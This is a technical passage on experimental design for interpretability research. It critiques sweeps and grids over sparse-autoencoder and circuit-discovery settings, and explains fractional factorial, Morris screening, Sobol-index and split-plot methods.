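Even a grid of two settings can reveal an interaction, provided the researchers report every cell and know how much repeated runs differ. In *CADENCE*, Duan, Naik and colleagues (2027) chose SAE settings for a model of electrocardiograms by crossing four widths (4,096, 8,192, 16,384 and 32,768) with four values of $k$ (32, 64, 128 and 256). For each combination, they recorded the explained variance, the share of dead features, and the number of features selective for a single diagnosis.

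Explained variance rose with $k$ but hardly changed with width. The share of dead features rose with both settings. The number of diagnosis-specific features peaked at $k$ = 128 and a width of 8,192, which Duan and colleagues chose for their main analysis. At $k$ = 128, the three wider dictionaries compare as follows:

| Width | Dead features | Live features (approx.) | Diagnosis-specific features |
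|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 21% | 6,500 | 459 |
| 16,384 | 49% | 8,400 | 458 |
| 32,768 | 70% | 9,800 | 440 |

The peak is almost flat in this direction. Duan and colleagues mention no repeated runs, and if the counts varied like independent random events, each would have a standard deviation of about 21, so even the gap between 459 and 440 could be noise. They describe the fall in diagnosis-specific features at $k$ = 256 as sharp, so that effect is more likely to be real. It is harder to tell whether width and $k$ interact, because calculating an interaction requires counts for a second value of $k$, which the paper shows only in a plot.

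Duan and colleagues also retrained the chosen configuration on about ten times as much data. Explained variance rose only from 0.968 to 0.970, while the share of dead features rose from 21% to 33%. They conclude that neither more data nor a larger dictionary improves the decomposition. But they varied the amount of data only at the chosen width. They did not report results for a wider dictionary trained on the larger dataset, where extra data seems most likely to help because the features fire more rarely.

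### Sparsity and training length

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found a clear interaction between $k$ and the length of training. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 features on Pythia-70M, using three seeds for each of three values of $k$, and saved every SAE at six points between 50 million and 1 billion tokens. They call a feature stable if both of the other seeds have a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. After 1 billion tokens, the results were:

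| $k$ | Features that never fire | Stable features |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.2% | 64.2% |
| 128 | 1.4% | 55.7% |
| 256 | 69.3% | 3.4% |

At $k$ = 64 and $k$ = 128, stability rose along an S-shaped curve as training went on, while at $k$ = 256 it stayed near zero. From 50 million to 1 billion tokens, the stable share rose from 15% to 76%. Those figures apparently apply to $k$ = 64 and count only features that matched in both other seeds or in neither. At $k$ = 256, the share of matching features never exceeded about 4%. Longer training therefore added about 60 percentage points at one sparsity level and almost nothing at the other, which gives an interaction of roughly 30 points (half the difference).

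A one-factor sweep could easily have misled an analyst here. Varying training length only at $k$ = 256 would have led to the conclusion that longer training does not make features more reproducible. Varying $k$ only between 64 and 128 would have shown a loss of 8.5 points, with no sign that doubling $k$ again would bring a further loss of 52 points. Gerasimov and colleagues stopped their sweep at $k$ = 80 and saw only a gentle decline.

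Dead features explain only part of the collapse, because only about 16% of active features were stable at $k$ = 256. Lowering the similarity threshold to a level based on chance for each $k$ raised the matching share at $k$ = 256 to no more than 15%, compared with at least 66% at the smaller values. One possible cause is that the activations have only 512 dimensions, so when an SAE can use 256 directions at once, many different dictionaries may reconstruct them about equally well. The training recipe could also be a cause. Lim and colleagues used the same learning rate and remedy for dead features at every $k$. A larger $k$ makes the average feature fire more often, which should keep more features alive, so a dictionary that is 69% dead suggests that the recipe was poorly suited to $k$ = 256.

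The design has 54 combinations of $k$, seed and training length but only nine training runs. Comparisons between training lengths are fairly precise because each run supplies all six lengths, while comparisons between values of $k$ have only three runs per value. All nine runs received the data in the same order, which Lim and colleagues think made the seeds easier to match.

They also tried to predict from a single run which features would be stable. At $k$ = 64, a classifier using six easily computed statistics scored a random stable feature above a random unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a feature's firing frequency alone. The best single predictor was crowding, the average similarity between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowded features recurred more often, although Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite. The classifier's performance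 depends on the same two settings as stability does. The 87% fell to 71% at $k$ = 256, and to 70% when they fitted the classifier at 50 million tokens and applied it at 1 billion.

### A penalty whose effect depends on the recipe

Jedryszek and Crook crossed a penalty on squared weights with two training recipes, using images of handwritten digits and three seeds. The enhanced recipe starts each decoder column in the same direction as the matching encoder row and keeps every decoder column at length one. The basic recipe does neither. The penalty raised the share of live features that recur across seeds far more under the enhanced recipe, but other measures from the same SAEs show a different pattern:

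| Recipe | Penalty | Shared live features | Features with a close match | Mean best-match similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | No | 0.0% | 3.6% | 0.24 |
| Basic | Yes | 2.9% | 7.4% | 0.51 |
| Enhanced | No | 1.7% | 48.3% | 0.48 |
| Enhanced | Yes | 22.5% | 42.9% | 0.39 |

For shared live features, the interaction is (20.8 − 2.9)/2, or about +9 percentage points. For mean similarity it is (−0.09 − 0.27)/2, or −0.18. The penalty and the enhanced recipe therefore reinforce each other on shared live features but work against each other on mean similarity, probably because the mean includes dead features. With both, 12.5% of all features and 22.5% of live features were shared. If every shared feature is live, only a little over half of the dictionary's features were live.

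The table can't show which part of the enhanced recipe interacts with the penalty, because the two parts always change together. The length constraint is a plausible candidate, since it confines the penalty to the encoder. Varying the two parts separately would take eight cells instead of four.

On Pythia-70M, Jedryszek and Crook kept the enhanced recipe and crossed the penalty with four values of $k$ from 40 to 320. At every $k$, the penalty raised the recurring share of live features from below 2% to about 35%, so there is little sign of an interaction on this measure. The number of recurring features grew much less, from at most 330 to about 600 at $k$ = 40, because the penalty killed most of the dictionary. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty works largely by choosing a smaller dictionary, and they suggest comparing the penalised SAE with an unpenalised one that has the same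 number of live features.

The same grid does show an interaction in the overlap between live decoder columns. The penalty lowered their mean absolute cosine similarity from 0.043 to 0.042 at $k$ = 40 and from 0.035 to 0.028 at $k$ = 320. The difference is tiny, but the standard deviation across seeds was at most 0.0002. A report that two settings do not interact should therefore specify the response variable.

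These results are hard to reconcile with those of Lim and colleagues, who used the same model and layer. Without the penalty, fewer than 10% of Jedryszek and Crook's features had a decoder column whose similarity to one in another seed was above 0.7. Lim and colleagues found that 64% of features matched at $k$ = 64, under a stricter rule that required a match in both other seeds. The dictionaries differed in width, and the studies may have differed in training length, which had a large effect in Lim and colleagues' grid. If Jedryszek and Crook's SAEs had trained for longer, the features might have agreed better even without the penalty, and adding it might have helped less. A grid that crosses the penalty with training length would test this.

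### Seven circuits that turn out to be a sweep

In work on circuit discovery, Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 that a circuit's faithfulness score can change considerably with apparently minor choices about how to disable the rest of the model. The score therefore partly reflects the experimenter's method. Later studies examined whether such choices also change which circuit the pipeline finds.

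Méloux and colleagues compared seven configurations on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, including the two that opened this report. They varied how the pipeline estimates an edge's effect, how it combines the estimates over prompts, and what value it substitutes. For each task, the table gives the overlap with a reference that Méloux and colleagues call the median circuit:

| Estimator | Combined by | Substitute value | Greater-Than | Indirect object | Subject–verb |
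|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients between inputs | Sum | Altered prompt | 0.571 | 0.182 | 1.000 |
| Gradients between inputs | Median | Altered prompt | 0.086 | 1.000 | 0.840 |
| Gradients between inputs | Sum | Average | 1.000 | 0.182 | 0.960 |
| Gradients between inputs | Sum | Average by position | 0.298 | 1.000 | 0.808 |
| One gradient | Sum | Altered prompt | 0.417 | 0.286 | 0.536 |
| Gradients between activations | Sum | Altered prompt | 0.098 | 0.125 | 0.531 |
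| Gradients at both ends | Sum | Altered prompt | 0.419 | 0.071 | 0.577 |

The seven configurations are a one-factor sweep around the top row, since each of the other six rows changes one setting from it. The full grid would have 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 configurations. A model with only additive effects has seven parameters: one for the baseline, three for the other estimators, one for the median and two for the other substitute values. It therefore fits any results from these seven configurations perfectly, leaving no data to estimate interactions or noise, so the results can't show whether combinations of settings caused the three overlaps between 0.07 and 0.10.

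Measuring an interaction between two settings generally takes four configurations, which combine each of two levels of one setting with each of two levels of the other. Additional configurations help only if they complete such a set, and no four of these seven form one.

The choice of reference makes the comparison look more like a grid than it is. For subject–verb agreement, the reference is the baseline circuit, so each overlap measures the effect of one change. Changing the estimator lowers the overlap to between 0.53 and 0.58, while the other changes leave it above 0.8. For indirect objects, the reference is a circuit that two other configurations both produce. Méloux and colleagues present the overlap of 0.071 as a disagreement between estimators, but the circuits being compared differ in two settings. Given the circuits' sizes and their overlaps with the reference, the overlap between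 the baseline circuit and the circuit from gradients at both ends could be as high as 0.6.

The circuits also differ in how well they reproduce the full model's answers. For indirect objects, all seven gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts, and for subject–verb agreement on at least 73%. Disagreement between two circuits that both fail in this way is weak evidence about what the model does. The Greater-Than circuits with overlaps of 0.086 and 0.098 are better evidence, because their answers and the reference circuit's each differed from the full model's on only about 20% of prompts. Those overlaps are also well below the mean of 0.33 from resampling the prompts on the same task and model.

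### A grid of 15,840 specifications

Mahale crossed settings on a much larger scale, using the software library that Miller and colleagues released. His study looks for the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small and varies seven factors:

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Discovery objective (how to score edges) | 7 planned, 6 usable |
| Ablation operator (how to disable an edge) | 7 |
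| Corruption (how to alter the prompt) | 4, for five of the operators |
| Evaluation metric | 4 |
| Threshold for accepting a circuit | 3 |
| Prompt variant | 2 |
| Seed (which prompts to sample) | 5 |

Two of the ablation operators never use an altered prompt, so there are 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations of operator and corruption. With six objectives, two prompt variants and five seeds, this makes 1,320 discovery runs. Combining each run with four metrics and three thresholds gives 15,840 specifications. All 220 runs with the seventh objective crashed because of an error in the library. Mahale did not fix the error because the library was part of what he was testing.

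In 8,279 specifications, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 produced 3,218 distinct circuits. Published code turned each circuit into a statement of its size and the layers most involved. Pairs of specifications gave different statements 73% of the time, with a 95% interval of 72.5% to 73.8%. This interval covers only resampling within the grid, not variation across other models or tasks.

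The flip rate depended on the wording, but no version of the statement was stable. Moving the boundaries between size categories gave rates from 70% to 77%. Leaving size out of the statement lowered the rate to 57%, and the coarsest statement, which allowed only two conclusions, still flipped in 40% of pairs.

Mahale then asked how much disagreement would remain if everyone used the same level of one factor:

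| Factor held fixed | Remaining flip rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation metric | 0.594 | 0.138 |
| Ablation operator | 0.701 | 0.030 |
| Discovery objective | 0.702 | 0.030 |
| Threshold | 0.707 | 0.025 |
| Corruption | 0.709 | 0.022 |
| Prompt variant | 0.723 | 0.008 |
| Seed | 0.731 | 0.001 |

The choice of metric matters most, but the flip rate would still be 0.59 if everyone used the same one. Mahale concludes that no single standard would solve the problem.

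The table also allows a rough estimate of how much the factors interact. If a share $p_c$ of specifications reaches conclusion $c$, then for a large grid

$$F \approx \sum_c p_c(1-p_c)$$

Each term is the variance of a yes-or-no variable for whether a specification reaches that conclusion. The flip rate can therefore be decomposed like a variance, and in a balanced grid each reduction in the table is one factor's main effect. The reductions add up to 0.25. Fixing all seven factors would leave a single specification and no disagreement, so the other 0.48, about two thirds of the total, must come from interactions or noise. The split is approximate because the surviving specifications are not balanced, but it suggests that main effects account for less than half of the disagreement.

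The sample of prompts may still matter, even though fixing the seed reduced disagreement only slightly. Suppose each specification reached its conclusion by tossing a coin, with a new toss for each seed. Two specifications would disagree half the time whether or not they used the same seed, so fixing the seed would not reduce disagreement, although the conclusions were pure noise. To measure the effect of resampling the prompts, the analyst has to hold the other six factors fixed and compare seeds. The same comparison would show how much of the unexplained two thirds is noise.

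### Uneven losses and a nested factor

Discarding the specifications that yielded no circuit especially affects the result for the metric. Comprehensiveness, which measures how much the behaviour suffers when the analyst removes the circuit, yielded a circuit in 3,947 of 3,960 specifications. Sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit performs by itself, yielded one in only 877. The other two metrics yielded one in 1,270 and 1,467.

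Mahale's formula for the remaining flip rate weights every pair of specifications equally, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the group's size. Comprehensiveness, the largest group, therefore has 77% of the weight when the metric is held fixed. The 0.594 figure mostly describes what would happen if everyone chose comprehensiveness, and agreeing on sufficiency instead might help either more or less than that. Mahale disclosed the uneven losses before the main run and reports them in full, but weighting all four metrics equally could still change the ranking of the factors.

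Circuit size depends on different factors than the conclusions do. Mahale split the variance in log circuit size and attributed 78.8% of it to an interaction between ablation and corruption. The ablation operator alone accounted for 4.4%, the threshold for 4.1% and the metric for 0.7%, and 11.5% was residual.

"Interaction" may be the wrong name for that large term. Corruption is *nested* in ablation, meaning that its levels exist only for some operators. If $c_j$ is the average effect of corruption $j$, and $(ac)_{ij}$ is the additional effect it has under operator $i$, a nested analysis estimates only their sum:

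$$c_{j(i)} = c_j + (ac)_{ij}$$

Suppose one way of altering the prompt made circuits ten times larger under all five operators that use altered prompts. That would be a main effect of corruption with no interaction, but a nested analysis would assign all of it to the combined term. Mahale lists no separate term for corruption, and his listed shares add up to 99.5%, so the combined term could contain a large main effect, a large interaction, or both. Each of the five operators was run with all four corruptions, so fitting a crossed model to those 20 combinations would separate the two effects without new runs.

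Mahale warns that a standards body guided by this analysis would standardise the ablation operator and remove almost none of the disagreement. That is true if only the operator is fixed, but the 78.8% is a reason to fix the operator and the corruption together, a case missing from the table of remaining flip rates. Because the statements include the circuit's size, fixing both could reduce disagreement by more than 0.05, the sum of the two separate reductions.

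### Circuit size is a result

The other settings in Mahale's grid determine the size of the circuit, which ranges from 10 to 10,000 edges. Comparing only circuits of the same size lowers the flip rate to 0.27 and removes more disagreement than fixing any one of the seven factors.

The lower figure overstates how stable the conclusions are for most of the circuits behind it. The flip rate was between 0.34 and 0.58 at every size from 10 to 2,000 edges, but exactly zero at 5,000 and 10,000 edges, because every circuit of those sizes led to the same statement. Those two sizes include 2,692 of the 7,561 specifications, and without them the size-matched flip rate is about 0.45. The agreement among very large circuits is also not very informative, since a circuit that includes nearly every component can't be used to locate the behaviour.

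Some of the low overlap between Mahale's circuits (a median of 0.04) also comes from comparing small circuits with large ones. A circuit of 10 edges and one of 10,000 can't have an overlap above 0.001, and such pairs make up 18% of the total.

Pooling the sizes also distorted one of the study's pre-registered findings. Across all pairs, the statements differed 73% of the time, but the circuits differed only 40% of the time in whether they got a given prompt right, which suggested that statements exaggerate differences in behaviour. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size, the gap fell short of his pre-registered threshold at six of the ten sizes, and at five it reversed. He reports both versions and recommends that similar studies break down their pooled results by size.

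Mahale registered his plan in advance and wrote scripts that recompute the reported numbers, but the study is a single-author preprint about one small model and one task. He also registered a smaller replication on Pythia-160M, with 924 discovery runs and three seeds instead of five, but had not run it when he published the paper in August 2026. No results seem to have appeared since.

### One mechanism or several

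The most serious objection to studies like Mahale's is that different circuits may describe the same mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) with a copying task. The prompt contains a random sequence of words, then unrelated words, then the start of the sequence again, and the model must produce the word that came next the first time. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands in the training data and used a mixed sample as a control. Combining five Pythia models, these five sets of words and three random draws gave 75 circuits.

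Circuits from different bands had different edges, and those for rarer words were larger. These differences could be mistaken for evidence that the models copy rare and common words differently, but edges found in only one band's circuits also improved performance on the other bands. In the four models larger than 70M, the edges that most bands shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also showed that the activations were interchangeable.

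Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that these tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers on a task with two rules. The model had to copy from the prompt when given one cue and recall a memorised answer when given the other. In six of these models, direct experiments confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the tests then detected differences in both structure and function. On the copying task, the tests might still have missed an advantage smaller than about one to three percentage points.

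Their results also suggest that a circuit's function can change less than its size when a setting changes. Moving to the next higher or lower pruning threshold changed circuit size by a factor of two to three, but changed how well circuits transferred between bands by at most 5.5 percentage points. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that circuits with almost no edges in common can each perform the same task faithfully. This suggests that the model contains several routes to the same answer, since a large shared core can't explain circuits with so little overlap.

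If this applies to Mahale's circuits, a high flip rate may mean only that different specifications selected different but equivalent circuits. Mahale replies that equivalent circuits would succeed and fail on the same prompts, whereas his agree on this with a kappa of only 0.015.

This is good evidence that the circuits are not interchangeable, but weaker evidence that they represent different mechanisms, because many of them barely work. Accuracy ranged from 0.51 to 0.95 across circuit sizes. If a circuit counts as correct when it scores the right name above the wrong one, 0.51 is close to chance, and two circuits at chance will be uncorrelated whatever the model does. At 0.95, kappa depends on a small number of failures. Kappa is more informative at sizes with intermediate accuracy, where it also stayed below 0.05, which supports Mahale's position.

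The two studies may also disagree because they search for circuits differently. Mahale's pipeline ranks edges by gradient-based estimates. Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC, a slower method that removes edges one by one and checks how each removal affects the model's output. When they compared ACDC with a gradient-based method at equal circuit sizes, ACDC's circuits recovered 79–99% of the full model's accuracy, while the other method's recovered only 2–15% in models larger than 160M parameters. Circuits that recover most of the model's accuracy could be interchangeable even if incomplete ones are not. Mahale's circuits come from GPT-2 small, which is below that size range, so it is unclear how far the comparison applies to them. Recomputing his flip rate and kappa using only circuits above a minimum accuracy would help settle this.

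The answer also depends on how the analyst runs a circuit. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. Two circuits tested this way could seem interchangeable because of connections that neither includes.

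Even if the objection is right, it protects only some conclusions. Many different circuits can support the claim that a model copies rare and common words by the same computation. But they would not establish that the early layers do the copying, because an equally good circuit might place it in the late layers.

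## Smaller designs and reporting within a compute budget

Mahale could do 1,320 discovery runs because scoring edges in GPT-2 small takes little compute. An analyst who must train an SAE for every configuration can't do as many. Seven settings at three levels each give $3^7$ = 2,187 configurations, and five seeds for each would take 10,935 trainings. A one-factor sweep needs only 15 configurations but can't detect interactions.

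A full grid of seven three-level settings has 2,187 configurations, but an additive model has only 15 parameters, one for the baseline and two for each setting. Interactions between pairs of settings add another 84, because there are 21 pairs with four parameters each. An analyst who ignores interactions among three or more settings could therefore use as few as 99 configurations, under 5% of the grid, though any smaller design would need stronger assumptions.

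### Running half the grid

Take the eight invented configurations of width (W), sparsity level (S) and pruning threshold (P) again, and suppose the analyst can run only four. A sensible-looking choice is W alone, S alone, P alone and all three together, with overlaps of 0.78, 0.78, 0.76 and 0.36. Each setting is high in two of the runs and low in the other two. The estimated effect of stricter pruning is

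$$\frac{0.76+0.36}{2} - \frac{0.78+0.78}{2} = -0.22$$

The estimated pruning effect of −0.22 is the sum of pruning's true main effect, −0.04, and the interaction between width and sparsity, −0.18. In these four runs, pruning is strict exactly when width and sparsity are both low or both high, so the data can't separate the two effects. Statisticians call such effects *aliases* of each other. The estimates for width and sparsity are both −0.20, which is correct because their aliases are zero. The analyst would therefore conclude that pruning matters most, although its true main effect is the smallest of the three.

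*Process Improvement*, a chapter of NIST's statistics handbook, gives a quick way to find aliases. With the levels coded as −1 and +1, the product of the three codes is +1 in all four runs, or I = WSP in NIST's notation. This equation is the design's *defining relation*. Multiplying both sides by P gives P = WS, because any column multiplied by itself is a column of ones. Similarly, W = SP and S = WP. Smaller fractions, such as a quarter or an eighth of the grid, have several products equal to I. A design's *resolution*, written in Roman numerals, is the number of letters in the shortest such product. This half has only WSP, so its resolution is III.

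| Resolution | Closest aliases of a main effect | Closest aliases of a two-factor interaction |
|---|---|---|
| III | Two-factor interactions | Main effects |
| IV | Three-factor interactions | Other two-factor interactions |
| V | Four-factor interactions | Three-factor interactions |

The four remaining configurations form an equally good half with the signs reversed. Their estimate for pruning is −0.04 + 0.18 = +0.14, so an analyst who picked that half would think stricter pruning helped. The average of the two estimates is the true main effect, and half their difference is the interaction, so running the second half later is a good way to check a surprising result from the first.

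A resolution III design relies on what NIST calls sparsity of effects, the assumption that interactions are small compared with main effects. That assumption is hard to defend for SAEs, because the interactions in Jedryszek and Crook's grid and in Lim and colleagues' were about as large as the main effects. With eight runs and three settings, NIST suggests running half the grid twice if the experimenter is confident that interactions are negligible and needs repeats, and running the full grid once otherwise. For SAEs, the full grid looks like the better choice.

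The savings grow with the number of settings. NIST describes a resolution IV design for four two-level factors in eight runs. Seven two-level settings need 128 runs in a full design, 16 at resolution IV and 8 at resolution III. A one-factor sweep of the same seven settings also needs eight runs, but it estimates each effect by comparing one run with one baseline run, which gives a variance of $2s^2$. The eight-run fraction compares the mean of four runs with the mean of the other four, which gives a variance of $s^2/2$. Its estimates have a quarter of the variance, but any interaction biases them.

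Choosing which setting to assign to each factor can limit the harm from interactions that share estimates. In NIST's 32-run design for eight factors, 15 of the 28 two-factor interactions share estimates with one another. The other 13, which are all the interactions involving either of two particular factors, do not. An analyst using this design should assign those two factors to the settings most likely to interact, such as width and sparsity level.

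Many pipelines mix yes-or-no choices with numerical settings that need three levels to reveal curvature. Connor and Young (1961), in *Fractional Factorial Designs for Experiments With Factors at Two and Three Levels*, constructed designs for this case. With these designs, main effects and two-factor interactions can be estimated free of one another if all higher-order interactions are negligible.

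### Sweeps from many starting points

Morris proposed another compromise in 1991, which Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli (2007) refined in *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models*. The analyst starts at a random configuration and changes one setting at a time in random order, keeping each change. With $k$ settings, the path has $k+1$ runs and gives one effect per setting. Doing this from $r$ random starting points takes $r(k+1)$ runs, so ten paths through seven settings take 80. Campolongo and colleagues say $r$ is typically between 10 and 50.

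Each step gives an *elementary effect*, the change in the response divided by the size of the step:

$$d_i(x) = \frac{y(x + \Delta e_i) - y(x)}{\Delta}$$

Here $e_i$ is a vector that changes only setting $i$, and each setting runs from 0 to 1. Morris summarised the elementary effects of each setting by their mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A large $\sigma$ means the effect depends on where the step starts, because the setting interacts with others or its effect is nonlinear.

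The mean $\mu$ can be close to zero for an important setting because positive and negative effects cancel. If raising the width adds 0.2 to the overlap at half the starting points and subtracts 0.2 at the others, $\mu$ is zero. Campolongo and colleagues therefore average the absolute effects, which gives $\mu^*$. $\mu^*$ doesn't show the direction of the effect, but computing $\mu$ as well takes no extra runs, so an analyst can report both.

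Morris's method can't show which settings interact with each other. Over all eight invented configurations, widening the dictionary has an effect of −0.02 half the time and −0.38 half the time, so $\mu^*$ is 0.20 and $\sigma$ is 0.18. Stricter pruning always has an effect of −0.04, so its $\sigma$ is zero. The analyst would learn that width needs further study and pruning probably doesn't, but would need a factorial follow-up to find that the effect of width depends on sparsity.

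Seed noise causes a more serious problem. Each elementary effect is calculated from the difference between two single runs. If runs have a standard deviation of $s$, full-range steps give an average absolute effect of about $1.13s$ even for a setting that does nothing. With $s$ = 0.05 that is 0.056, more than the true effect of pruning. Shorter steps increase this false effect, because the formula divides the noise by $\Delta$. An analyst using $\mu^*$ should first repeat one configuration with several seeds to estimate this noise floor.

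Campolongo and colleagues consider $\mu^*$ sufficient for a reliable ranking of settings. Mara (2022), in a conference talk on screening methods, says that screening gives a qualitative indicator and no ranking. With noisy runs and ten paths, Mara's position is safer. An analyst can use the method to discard settings that clearly don't matter, and leave the rest unranked.

The analyst can also change settings in groups, such as all those that affect SAE training. This requires fewer runs but can't separate the effects of the settings within a group.

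### Shares of variance

Sobol indices divide up the variance of the response over the whole space of configurations. For setting $X_i$, the first-order index and the total index are

$$S_i = \frac{V\big(E(Y \mid X_i)\big)}{V(Y)}, \qquad S_{Ti} = \frac{E\big(V(Y \mid X_{\sim i})\big)}{V(Y)}$$

where $X_{\sim i}$ means all the settings except $X_i$. The first-order index is the share of variance that would disappear, on average, if everyone agreed on one value of the setting. The total index is the share that would remain, on average, if everyone agreed on everything else. The gap between them is due to interactions. If the total index is close to zero, the analyst can fix the setting anywhere in its range with little effect on the result.

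In the invented grid, with every configuration weighted equally, width and sparsity each have a first-order index of 0.35 and a total index of 0.64. Both of pruning's indices are 0.01. The first-order indices add up to 0.72, and the remaining 0.28 is the interaction.

In Mahale's results, the reduction in the flip rate from fixing one factor, divided by the original flip rate, is approximately that factor's first-order index. For the evaluation metric, it is 0.138/0.732, or 0.19. Mahale doesn't report total indices, which would show how much disagreement each factor could still cause once analysts had agreed on the other six.

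The main obstacle is the number of runs, which Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues call critical in *Variance-based sensitivity analysis*. The method Campolongo and colleagues use to estimate total indices requires $N(k+1)$ runs, where $N$ is the size of a random sample and $k$ is the number of inputs. For a test function with 20 inputs, they used 21,504 runs to estimate total indices and as few as 210 to estimate $\mu^*$. With $N = 1{,}024$, estimating total indices for seven settings would take 8,192 runs. That is feasible for pruning thresholds applied to stored scores, but not for settings that require training an SAE on each run.

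Noise inflates total indices as well. *Saltelli Algorithm* gives a common estimator of the numerator, due to Jansen:

$$E\big(V(Y \mid X_{\sim i})\big) \approx \frac{1}{2M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left(y_j - y_j^{(i)}\right)^2$$

Here $y_j$ and $y_j^{(i)}$ come from configurations that differ only in setting $i$. Independent noise in the two runs adds $s^2$ to this average. With $s$ = 0.05, pruning's total index would rise from 0.01 to 0.09. The analyst can estimate $s^2$ from repeated runs and subtract it from the average.

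The interpretation also assumes that the settings vary independently. Mahale's corruption factor breaks this assumption because it is nested in the ablation operator. The indices are shares, so they also depend on which levels the analyst includes. *HyperSHAP* (Wever, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two settings, one with two levels and the other with more, that each add 1 to performance at their best level and nothing otherwise. If each setting's levels are equally likely and the second setting has ten, the first setting's variance is 0.25 and the second's is 0.09. The first looks almost three times as important only because it has fewer bad levels.

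### Fitting a model to the runs

When each run takes a lot of compute, an analyst can fit a regression model, or surrogate, that predicts the response from the settings, and evaluate it as often as needed. Functional ANOVA splits the variance of the surrogate's predictions into main effects and interactions, as Sobol indices do.

HyperSHAP uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors. To explain why a particular configuration's result differs from the default's, one version changes each subset of settings in turn and records the response. It then divides each interaction equally among the settings involved. In the invented grid, making all three changes to the baseline lowers the overlap by 0.44. Width and sparsity have effects of −0.02 each when changed alone, and changing both adds a further −0.36. Width and sparsity therefore get −0.20 each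 and pruning gets −0.04, which add up to the full loss. Equal division is a convention, and the total for width doesn't show that nearly all of it depends on sparsity. Wever and colleagues also compute Shapley interactions, which show this dependence.

The exact calculation for seven settings needs results for all 128 combinations of default and new values, so the surrogate usually has to predict most of them. A surrogate fitted only to the four runs of a one-factor sweep has no data showing that the overlap falls to 0.36. The training runs have to be spread over the space of settings. The analyst should also test the surrogate on runs that weren't used to fit it, because functional ANOVA will describe the surrogate precisely even if the surrogate is wrong.

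Wever and colleagues found that lower-order effects explained most performance gains on benchmarks for tuning machine-learning models. This result gives some support to designs that ignore higher-order interactions. But they measured predictive performance, and settings might affect explanations differently.

### One training, many thresholds

All these methods treat all runs as taking the same amount of compute. In an SAE pipeline, changing the width requires retraining, while changing the pruning threshold takes seconds. A *split-plot design* takes advantage of this difference. Ronald Fisher developed it for farming experiments, where an irrigation method has to cover a whole field (the whole plot) but each part of the field (a subplot) can have its own fertiliser.

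In a split-plot design for an interpretability pipeline, each trained SAE corresponds to a field in an agricultural trial, and several analyses share it. Two widths, three sparsity levels and five seeds require 30 trainings. Applying four thresholds and two evaluation metrics to each SAE gives 240 outcomes. Independent runs would train a separate SAE for each outcome, which requires 240 trainings. If each training takes ten GPU-hours and each later analysis takes a tenth of a GPU-hour, the split-plot design uses 324 GPU-hours and independent runs use 2,424.

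The 240 outcomes are not 240 independent runs, because the eight from each SAE share its training noise. The usual model has two error terms:

$$y = (\text{effects of the settings}) + \gamma_{\text{SAE}} + \varepsilon$$

The first, $\gamma$, has variance $\sigma_w^2$ and is the same for all outcomes from one SAE. The second, $\varepsilon$, has variance $\sigma^2$ and differs for each outcome. The effect of width compares 15 SAEs with 15 others. The difference between two thresholds compares outcomes from the same 30 SAEs, so $\gamma$ cancels:

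$$\text{Var}(\text{width}) = 2\left(\frac{\sigma_w^2}{15}+\frac{\sigma^2}{120}\right), \qquad \text{Var}(\text{threshold}) = \frac{2\sigma^2}{60}$$

Suppose $\sigma_w$ is 0.05 and $\sigma$ is 0.02. An analyst who treats all 240 outcomes as independent combines the two sources of noise and gets both standard errors wrong, in opposite directions:

| Comparison | Correct standard error | Standard error if all 240 are independent |
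|---|---|---|
| Two widths | 0.018 | 0.007 |
| Two thresholds | 0.004 | 0.010 |

The first mistake makes chance differences between widths look real, and the second can hide a real effect of the threshold. Adding thresholds and metrics barely improves the estimate of the width effect, because it shrinks only the second term in that estimate's variance.

| Effect | Error term | Degrees of freedom for error |
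|---|---|---|
| Width, sparsity level, and their interaction | Differences between SAEs with the same settings | 24 |
| Threshold, metric, and every interaction that includes either | Differences within SAEs, after removing the average effects | 168 |

The interaction between width and threshold belongs in the second row, so the design measures it more precisely than the main effect of width. (The 24 assumes separate seeds for each configuration. If all six configurations share the same five seeds, the analyst should treat seeds as blocks, which leaves 20.)

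Jones and Nachtsheim (2009), in *Split-Plot Designs*, show how much the choice of error term can matter. In a corrosion experiment, engineers heated a furnace six times, twice at each of three temperatures, with four differently coated steel bars inside each time. Treating the 24 bars as independent gives p-values of 0.003 for temperature, 0.386 for coating and 0.852 for their interaction. The correct analysis gives 0.209, 0.002 and 0.024, so all three conclusions reverse at the 5% level. Robinson, Brenneman and Myers (2009) note that people generally lack an intuitive understanding of these error structures, so the mistake is probably not rare.

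The standard model is still too simple for thresholds. The circuit at a strict threshold is a subset of the circuit at a looser one, so results at neighbouring thresholds are more alike than results at distant ones, and the figure of 168 may overstate the evidence. A simple remedy is to calculate the difference between two thresholds separately for each SAE and analyse those 30 differences.

### Thirty trainings, three ways

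Suppose an analyst has enough compute to train 30 SAEs. The response is the overlap with a fixed reference explanation, and training noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. Under any design, the analyst can vary thresholds after training with almost no extra compute.

A sweep could test three widths and three sparsity levels, which makes five configurations because both sets include the baseline. With six seeds per configuration, the estimated difference between the baseline and each other configuration has a standard error of 0.029. The sweep suits an analyst who has already published an explanation at the default settings and wants to know whether changing one setting would have altered it.

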